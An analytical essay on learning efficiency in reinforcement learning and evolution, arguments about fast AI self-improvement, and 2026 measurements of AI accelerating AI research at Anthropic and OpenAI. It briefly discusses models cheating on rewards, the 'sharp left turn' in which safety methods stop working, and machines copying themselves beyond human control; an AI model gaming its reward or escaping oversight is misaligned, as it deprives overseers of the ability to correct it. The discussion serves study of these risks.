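Methods also differ in how much they learn from each example. In supervised learning, a language model predicts every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and gets a correction for each. If it gave the right token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning where the only feedback is final success or failure, an attempt thousands of tokens long provides at most one bit on average, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits.

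Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the gap at a factor of about 1,000 per token. If that is right, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold what the model learns. The AI company tested this with LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough, and it learned as well as the full model. This fits the estimate, but it doesn't show that the model absorbed close to 320,000 bits. For comparison, Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had room in its parameters for about 3 bits per token of training text.

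Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, even though the few bits it receives suggest it should be extremely slow. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that these bits are more useful because they all concern the task, while most corrections in supervised learning concern incidental word choices. The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation gives a correction for every token. The explanation is openly speculative, but it accounts for why reinforcement learning works this well only on models that already succeed some of the time, since a few bits can redirect existing abilities but can't teach a language from nothing.

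Natural selection faces the same shortage in a more severe form. An animal's death doesn't reveal which of its genes was at fault. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to running a business in which the only feedback on billions of decisions is whether the firm goes bankrupt. He describes methods that divide up the blame more and more finely:

- An evolutionary method compares only the final scores of whole networks.
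- A basic policy gradient, the kind of reinforcement learning now common for language models, treats every action in a won game as good and every action in a lost game as bad. If a program wins 12 of 100 games of Pong, with 200 actions in each, it makes 2,400 actions more likely and 17,600 less likely. Many individual labels are wrong, but over thousands of games the errors tend to cancel.
- A method with a model of its surroundings can trace how each action led to the result. One such method, PILCO, learned to balance a pole in about 10 attempts, where policy gradients can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computing to handle much harder problems.

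In video games, methods that used gradients needed between a third and a tenth as many attempts as an evolutionary method. But Qiu and colleagues report that, for language models, their evolution strategy needed fewer samples than reinforcement learning. Whether gradients save samples therefore seems to depend on the starting point and the task, even though their advantage in direction comes from geometry.

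### What corresponds to evolution?

Comparing gradient descent with natural selection may also mix up two levels. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, observes that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and how it learns, while gradient descent adjusts a network whose structure and learning rule engineers have already chosen. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning during one animal's life, and the engineers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

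The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in reply that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but noted that others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, thought evolution might become the better comparison if future AI systems do much more learning about how to learn. A third reader compared gradient descent to the way *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium swims straight for longer when conditions are improving and otherwise tumbles into a new direction, so it gradually moves toward food without evolving.

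Natural selection and training both make small changes guided by local differences, and neither guarantees that what it produces will pursue the score that shaped it. But their rates can't be compared by setting four billion years of evolution against a few months of training, because evolution also had to find the learning method that training starts with.

### Moving fast in circles

A search method with a strong local direction can still go round in circles. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. If that version always plays rock, the program learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, like the yeast clones that beat their parents but often lost to their founder. A faster computer would speed up this cycle without producing a better player.

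Exact gradients don't solve this. Suppose one player chooses a number *x* and another chooses a number *y*. The first scores *x* × *y* and the second scores the negative of that. When both numbers are 0, neither player can gain by changing their own. If they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and at each step both change their number by a tenth of the slope of their own score, they circle this point once in about 63 steps. They end up about 37% further from it than they began, even though every move was in the player's best direction.

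Part of the trouble is that each player's improvement changes the problem the other has to solve. Gwern describes the same difficulty when programs are trained to play as a team, because each update also changes the teammates and can disrupt the signals they had learned to use.

One remedy is to train against many earlier versions as well as the latest. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has to face all three past strategies can no longer do well by always playing one move. Engineers can also keep old versions just for testing, as Lenski's group does with frozen bacteria. Neither step guarantees progress, but testing against a fixed set of opponents will at least reveal cycling, even when each new version beats the one before it.

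### Proxies, and slower loops that correct them

A method can also make steady progress on a fixed scale that measures the wrong thing. This can happen when the scale is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the designers want. In a team game, the points a player earns during a match are a proxy for winning. A program can learn from them quickly because they come often, but it might collect points while neglecting its teammates and lose the match.

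Hoy and colleagues measured how far a reward can differ from the broader quality that users want. They trained their model on the four tasks in turn, rewarding only the current task, and then tested its general knowledge with MMLU. Under evolution strategies, the model improved at the tasks, but its MMLU score fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. Under GRPO, the score rose slightly, to 78.3%. The drop occurred because large random changes to the model's parameters damaged general knowledge, which the reward did not measure, and not because the model had found a way to cheat. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of loss, with parameters drifting about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO.

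Better alignment with the measured objective doesn't always protect everything else. On a test of following instructions, the ranking reversed, with the score rising by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and falling by 1.3 under GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues pushed the finished models further along each method's direction, GRPO's direction also damaged general abilities more over the same distance. A precise method does less incidental damage mainly because it doesn't have to move as far.

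Cheating is a different failure, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies are less prone to it than reinforcement learning. They argue that the method rewards a group of slightly different models, so a trick that works only at one exact setting scores badly. This is a plausible defence against fragile tricks, but it wouldn't help if the reward were wrong for the whole group, since they would all steer the search towards the same mistake.

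Gwern's answer to the proxy problem is to combine a fast inner loop, which learns from a rich but possibly misleading signal, with a slow outer loop, which selects on the result that matters. His example is a set of 30 programs that learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each match, a program learned by gradient descent from its own points system. Between matches, the outer loop replaced programs that won less often with mutated copies of better ones, and the mutations could change how many points each event was worth. A program might learn a misleading points system very well, but it would then lose matches and be replaced.

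He sees the same arrangement elsewhere. Evolution selects slowly on reproduction, but the brains it produced learn within seconds. Companies can plan by any internal measure, such as daily users, but those that never make a profit eventually go bankrupt. The outer loop is wasteful, but it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what leads to success.

The outer loop can correct the inner one only if its own measure is right. Winning is exactly what the designers of a game-playing program want, but profit and reproduction are at best proxies for what people value. The outer loop also has to act before the damage is too great, and it is slow by design. Two loops seem a good solution for an AI system whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to observe, but they offer much less protection against a rare mistake that nobody can undo.

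### Selection among machines

Some writers on AI safety object to treating evolution as just another algorithm, and a poor one. A programmer can replace a genetic algorithm with gradient descent, but can't remove selection from the world in which programs and machines exist. Software, chips and data centres vary, and variants whose effects lead to more copies or longer use tend to become more common, whether or not anyone chose them for that reason. Variants also don't have to arise at random, since learning produces new ones, and useful code can spread across the world in seconds, without needing a new generation.

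This is a fair criticism of any comparison that reduces evolution to random mutation inside one computer. It also fits the broad definition of selection, which allows designed variants. But Lewontin's conditions still have to hold, and they don't always. Gwern thinks companies have hardly evolved in this sense because, although they differ and many go bankrupt, an excellent company can't make another just like itself. Software copies almost perfectly, so it meets that condition easily. But AI systems, together with their buildings, power supplies and staff, are much more like companies.

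Selection among machines, where it operates, favours whatever gets copied and kept. At present that depends largely on what people buy, install and switch off, so selection partly follows human choices, including choices based on misleading measures of quality. The more copying and maintenance machines do for themselves, the less selection follows those choices. The objection is therefore right that there is a source of direction outside the training objective, but the strength of that source depends on who controls the copying.

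## Does the history of evolution support the claim that AI will improve itself fast?

Yudkowsky's argument about fast self-improvement concerns an AI system that could redesign its own way of learning. Neither evolution nor human technology provides an example of this, so he has to extrapolate from processes that lacked this ability.

### The argument in four steps

The argument in the Read the Sequences essay has three premises and a conclusion:

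1. Natural selection and the human brain, the two main optimisers so far, have each worked by a nearly fixed process.
2. Their products still improved at an accelerating rate, because each innovation made others possible.
3. An AI system that could redesign itself completely would have no fixed process.
4. Its improvement over time should therefore follow a different curve from any in Earth's history.

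The first premise covers brains as well as genes. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies, so cats' brains have added little over the long run. Humans pass on skills through language and writing, so their technology accumulates, but the people who build it have the same brain regions as the first farmers. Yudkowsky counts writing and science as improvements in how people think, though shallow ones compared with the brain itself.

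The conclusion is compatible with a new curve that isn't steep. Yudkowsky expects that an AI system too weak to improve its own design would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also says that the whole argument is reasoning by analogy, and that other beliefs he doesn't explain in the essay guided his choice of analogies.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the first nuclear reactor to show that extrapolating from a past trend can mislead. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod in stages out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. But once each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Fermi knew the level would keep rising because he understood the physics, whereas someone who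 had seen only the earlier readings would have expected it to settle again. Yudkowsky notes that nobody understands the design of minds that well, and he doesn't claim that AI would behave like uranium.

### The returns exponent

The disagreement about AI can be written as a simple equation:

dI/dt = k × Iʳ.

I is the system's capability, dI/dt is how fast it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, says how strongly present capability raises the rate of further improvement. If r is 0, capability makes no difference to the rate. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is 2, it improves four times as fast. Starting from I = 1, with k = 1, capability grows as follows:

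| r | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | – |

When r is 2, capability becomes infinite at t = 1. No real system can have infinite capability, so the equation must stop applying before t = 1, but improvement could be very fast until it does. At t = 0.5 the four cases are still similar, so a short record of improvement is poor evidence about r.

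The exponent r is the sum of two parts, a and b. The first, a, is how past improvements affect the difficulty of the next one. It is positive if innovations make others possible and negative if the easiest improvements come first. The second, b, is how much a more capable system speeds up the work of improving it, and it is zero as long as the optimising process stays fixed. In these terms, premise 2 is that a has been positive, and premise 3 is that a self-improving AI would add a positive b. If a is 0.3, growth stays slower than exponential when b is 0.5 (r = 0.8) but becomes explosive when b is 1 (r = 1.3).

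The best-measured biological case doesn't fit premise 2. The power law for Lenski's *E. coli* solves this equation with an r of about −9.5, so a population that has become 10% fitter improves about 60% more slowly. Those bacteria live in a constant environment, whereas life as a whole has had new environments and new ways of living to exploit. But the case shows that a fixed process doesn't guarantee that its products will improve at an accelerating rate.

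Yudkowsky also makes an argument about r itself. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that a self-improving system should either stall quickly or explode, because anything in between would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". Phil Goetz, a contributor to the site LessWrong, objected that this intuition is convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts growth.

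In the equation, any r between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes, so the range between those outcomes is fairly wide. Over a thousandfold improvement in capability, the doubling time only doubles with an r of 0.9 and only halves with an r of 1.1, so both would look much like steady exponential growth over that range.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky doubts that mathematics can quantitatively predict the path of self-improvement, because real progress includes sudden insights and bottlenecks. A reader asked how he could then know that the middle path was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that judging the size of a target is a different problem from predicting an exact course. That is true, but he would still need a reason to think the target is small.

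The equation describes speed but assumes a fixed direction and a fixed measure of capability. If k is positive, capability (I) can never fall. The equation can't represent a program that cycles through the same strategies because each version only has to beat the last, or one that gets better at a proxy and worse at what people want. The exponent r also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of that capability grows at a constant rate, so using the logarithm as the measure gives an r of 0.

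### Did intelligence become harder to evolve?

The main evidence about *a* is Yudkowsky's claim that later gains in human intelligence didn't take exponentially longer than earlier ones. By the dates he uses, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier upright-walking relative, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

He expects critics to say that these are just three named fossils, and that the first stage might have brought much less or much more improvement than the second. He replies that brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He grants that brain size does not directly measure intelligence. A steady rise in volume could have accompanied a slowing or an accelerating rise in the ability to reason.

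He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us. While our ancestors struggled to turn a simple protolanguage into one with complex grammar, chimpanzees would have had time to develop their own protolanguage. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some species had to be first, and a few million years gave the others little time to catch up. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, did come close before they died out.

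A more serious problem is that the argument assumes selection on the brain was roughly constant. Yudkowsky himself thinks it probably intensified, because success among early humans depended more and more on intelligence. If selection had been ten times as strong during the second stage as during the first, and the two stages had brought equal gains, the second gain would have required 5.6 times as much selection as the first, even though it took less time.

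He has two replies. One is that stronger selection does little to speed up the evolution of complex machinery. If one gene helps only when another is present, selection can't favour it much until the other is common. He thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, a conclusion Worden also reached from his speed limit.

In his other reply, he uses standard formulas for new mutations. A mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* probability of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ *s* generations to spread, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750 generations. If the advantages of better brains had shrunk very much, the evolution of better brains would nearly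 have stopped.

But these formulas limit how far the *fitness* advantages could have fallen, and we can infer little from them about the gains in ability behind those advantages. When people compete with one another, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection, where everyone might prefer the cleverest available mate. It would also apply to competition for status or allies. So the same 3% fitness advantage could reflect a large improvement in reasoning at one stage and a tiny one at another.

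The record of human evolution is therefore modest evidence against a steep rise in the difficulty of improving intelligence between apes and humans. It gives no evidence about the difficulty beyond human level, the range that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

### Evolutionary and engineering difficulty

Yudkowsky thinks that if intelligence was easy for evolution to improve, it is unlikely to be hard for engineers to improve, because engineers can plan ahead. For example, freely rotating wheels are efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, as in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule that carries energy in cells. Evolution needs every step to bring a benefit, and few intermediate forms of a wheel are useful, so it rarely produces one. An engineer can picture the whole wheel before making any part of it. Yudkowsky concludes that a problem's difficulty for evolution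 should be an upper limit on its difficulty for engineers.

An upper limit on how hard each stage is for engineers does not determine how quickly they will complete one stage relative to another. Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI system at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach human level. This could happen even if both stages were easier for engineers than for evolution, as long as the first was far easier and the second only slightly easier. He would be astonished if it did, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have done most of the work of building a human one.

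As an exception, he allows that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks with a system that is nothing like its brain, just as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. Such a system's methods might not extend to human abilities. This exception looks closer to actual AI development than his main case, since engineers train networks on human writing and have never rebuilt an ape's brain. If so, evolution is a poor guide to which abilities will be hard to add.

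The upper limit may also fail in some cases. Yudkowsky notes that when he wrote, engineers hadn't built a fully self-replicating machine, although cells have copied themselves for billions of years.

### Observer bias

Any species that can study how its intelligence evolved must come from a planet where intelligence did evolve. We would therefore find ourselves on such a planet even if human intelligence had been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

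Yudkowsky explains the effect with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so very few lockpickers open all five. Among those who do, the hundred-hour locks typically take no longer than the ten-hour ones, because a hundred-hour lock has the same chance of opening, about 1%, in the first hour as in the fourth. The successful lockpickers' times are therefore almost no help in working out which locks were hardest.

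If the history of life included several steps this improbable, they should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. With five such steps scattered at random over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any particular one took less than 5 million years is about 0.6%, so the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is unlikely to include one. Yudkowsky thinks the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice probably don't include one either. The origin of life and the first many-celled organisms are better candidates.

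By this reasoning, the hominid evidence avoids the most extreme form of bias, but the human lineage is still a selected case, as it was for trends in primate intelligence. Also, a step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, so we couldn't use even a correct list of hard steps to predict where AI research will get stuck.

### Pope's objection: culture removed a bottleneck

The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly jump across many areas while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) offers another explanation for humanity's sudden success: human culture preserves some of what individuals learn, whereas in most animals nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies.

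Pope estimates that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In the same period, natural selection makes one small change to the genes. If people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The figure is very rough because it treats an update in one brain and a generation of selection as equal in value, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better.

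Evolution started billions of separate brains from scratch, whereas AI developers put most of their computing power into large training runs, so they waste far less learning. Each new AI model also starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only 11% as much as the newest. Even if developers could reuse all of that, the gain would be tiny compared with what humans gained from culture.

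Pope concludes that if we know why human progress jumped, and that AI training lacks the same cause, the jump is no reason to expect one in AI. I find this convincing for that particular jump, though Pope's account explains its size better than its timing. Many animals learn from their parents and companions, so what one generation learned was never entirely lost to the next. Some change in human brains or social life must have allowed culture to build on itself, and that change could have been small.

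His objection matters less for an AI system that redesigns itself. He accepts that AI could improve quickly if AI systems did AI research, and that progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They might also speed up their own progress by seeking out new training data, although he expects them to need real experiments when they move into a new field. He thinks either process would be less abrupt than the rise of culture and would leave more room for testing.

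Humans could never redesign their own brains, as Pope also points out, so our history contains no feedback loop of this kind. Yudkowsky's first premise is the same. He therefore expects AI to follow a different curve, while Pope concludes that we should study AI development instead of evolution. Pope's approach seems better for estimating b, because b was almost zero in human history, so we can't use that history to estimate how large b would be once the loop existed.

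### Thorstad's objection: diminishing returns

Many improvements become harder to find as research goes on. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the problems cause this slowdown, not the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

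The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, even though the problem was getting harder. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the doubling continued only because companies spent far more on research. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mistakenly attributed this progress to roughly constant effort. The hominid argument could contain the same mistake. Economists can look up how much money went into chips, but nobody has a comparable record of how strongly selection acted on our ancestors' brains.

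But diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's capability takes 50% more research than the previous one, but also lets the system do research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and ten doublings take only 3.8 times as long as the first. This corresponds to an r of about 1.4. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the previous one, it takes 25% longer, and ten doublings take about 33 times as long as the first. In that case r is about 0.7. Research gets harder in both cases, so we can't tell from the drug figures alone which is closer to AI. Thorstad himself notes that some models in favour of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns.

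His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI could make nine tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would run at most ten times as fast. Factories, power supplies and mining might be the slow parts. In the equation, b would shrink as the remaining work took up more of the time. But a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of research into one, which would matter a great deal even if growth then levelled off.

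Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth would last long enough. A 1960 model fit the growth of the world's population up to then and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth later slowed. An r above 1 over a short period is therefore weak evidence that r will stay above 1 over many doublings.

He is less convincing when he argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. His broader complaint is fair. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who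 claims that intelligence grew at a similar rate needs to define intelligence in a way that makes this plausible.

These objections are strongest against the fastest scenarios. Similarly, the abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but treats it as credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

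### Goetz's forecast from information

In *Information theory and FOOM* (2009), Phil Goetz tried to derive a quantitative forecast from evolution and reached a view even more extreme than Yudkowsky's. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.) He measured evolution's output by protein domains, the modules that make up proteins. About 64% of known domains appeared before complex cells split from bacteria and their relatives, roughly two billion years ago. He argued that evolution has therefore produced new genetic information more and more slowly, even as the most intelligent animals became more intelligent, so each additional bit must have added more intelligence than the last.

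Science seemed to show the opposite. The numbers of scientists and papers doubled every 10 to 15 years, while important knowledge doubled perhaps every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. If an AI system could use data as efficiently as evolution used genes, it might draw far more discoveries from existing knowledge than people have. Goetz called several of his assumptions irresponsible and described his claim that producing knowledge from data is like producing intelligence from genes as the "weak point".

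Another reader observed that if you cut up a working computer program and rearrange the pieces, it has as many bits as before but no longer does anything useful. A third, timtyler, thought two data points were weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since bacteria are still evolving. Goetz replied that even bacteria seemed to have gained about three quarters of their domains in the first third of life's history, or six times as fast as afterwards. But a reader called taw listed reasons why domains may look older than they are. For example, genes can move between distant species, which makes a recent domain look like one inherited from a common ancestor.

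Gwern questioned the other half of the argument, that a little more genetic information could produce much more intelligence. If that were true, he would expect researchers to find single genes with large effects on human intelligence. They had instead found many variants with tiny effects, which looked to him like diminishing returns.

The forecast also depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula. Goetz assumed that intelligence is proportional to *e* raised to the power *e*ⁱ, where *i* is the amount of genetic information. Under this formula, intelligence rises by a factor of about 10¹⁵ when *i* goes from 3 to 4. If intelligence were instead proportional to *i*², it would rise by a factor of only 1.8. Even if his evidence were sound, it could show only that returns increase, which is true of both formulas, so the enormous numbers come from the formula rather than from biology.

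### Which premises evolution can inform

Evolution is good evidence for the first premise as it applies to natural selection. Mutation rates and the supply of useful variants can evolve, as the bacteria and digital organisms showed, but the cycle of variation and selection has stayed much the same.

The second premise, also a claim about history, is only partly true. Adaptation slowed in Lenski's bacteria, while the most complex forms of life became more complex in ways that no agreed scale can measure. Hanson's reading of past growth gives little support to the idea that the largest accelerations came from changes to the process itself. Evolution can show that innovations sometimes make others possible, but it doesn't provide a value of a that would apply to AI research.

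The third premise is about what AI systems can do, so fossils are not evidence for or against it. It can also be true to different degrees. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the research to AI systems doing most of it. The fixed process might therefore disappear gradually as AI takes over one research task after another, and each stage could have its own r.

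If the third premise holds, it is reasonable to conclude that AI will follow a different curve, but progress could still be slow. Its speed depends on how quickly AI research becomes harder, how much the research speeds up as AI systems improve, and which parts of the work those systems can't speed up. Researchers can measure all three, provided they compare successive systems on the same scale and count the people, computing power and time that each improvement took.

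## What have AI systems that help build AI shown so far?

In 2026, the companies that build the largest AI models began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their research. The figures measure three different things: how much of the work AI does, how much faster the companies produce finished output, and whether the models are improving faster. AI could do most of the work without speeding up output much, and output could grow without the next model arriving any sooner.

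### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an index of how far it has automated its research. By that index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias those models share, such as overrating AI's contribution, could affect the whole series.

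The share of tasks led by AI can rise without AI replacing anyone. If a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI takes on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the tasks while people do as much as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through a task over many steps, complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

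Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

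People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. The researchers who ran the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

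Estimates of how much AI contributes to coding at Google depend on what is counted. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of the code changes that go to review involve very little human interaction.

### From activity to output

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it together with everything else, and these steps take time even if the code is written instantly.

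The downloads are harder to interpret. Users have limited time, so a new program often takes users from an older one. Total downloads could stay level even if every program got better, just as a population's average relative fitness stays at 1 however well adapted it becomes. Flat downloads are evidence that the extra software didn't attract many extra users, but not that it was worthless.

The same difficulty affects measurements inside AI companies. The median OpenAI researcher used about $1,500 worth of agent work a day in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers were running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure inputs to research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such increases in activity do not establish that science is moving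 faster. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, expected overall progress to lag behind these increases because research has many possible bottlenecks.

At Anthropic, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, thinks the figure is still informative. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

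A simple version of such a model raises coding and all other work to powers that reflect their importance, then multiplies the results. If the two matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is worth only a fourfold rise, and research only doubles. He presents the conclusion as his own and says that others at METR disagree.

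Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with the model Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system.

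Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even a fourfold gain would be extraordinary. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely. People who report such a gain are probably estimating how long their latest task would have taken by hand, and leaving out tasks that AI didn't speed up or that they wouldn't otherwise have attempted.

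### Is capability rising faster?

The research group Epoch AI measures capability itself by combining many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year for the models it has tracked since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, and the two figures cover different periods.

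Epoch found that growth in the index's best score had already sped up once, becoming about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This was roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. AI was doing little AI research then, so an acceleration on its own isn't evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

It is also easy to think a curve bends when it doesn't. To guard against this, Epoch AI fits eight mathematical curves to capability records, starting with a straight line, and does this with the data arranged in four ways. One arrangement fills in the gaps between record-setting models, because otherwise a company that released models more often would seem to be making faster progress. Epoch reports the same broad conclusions for all four arrangements.

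The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change.

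*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. One reason may be that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR warns of this in its summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also warns that the index is biased towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. But it also points to signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that the index has sometimes understated the models' real-world effect.

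The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in 2026 and no other change in pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Outsiders can't test the internal models that count against this reading, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would have shown others how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but without it the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

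METR's doubling is closer than it looks to Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

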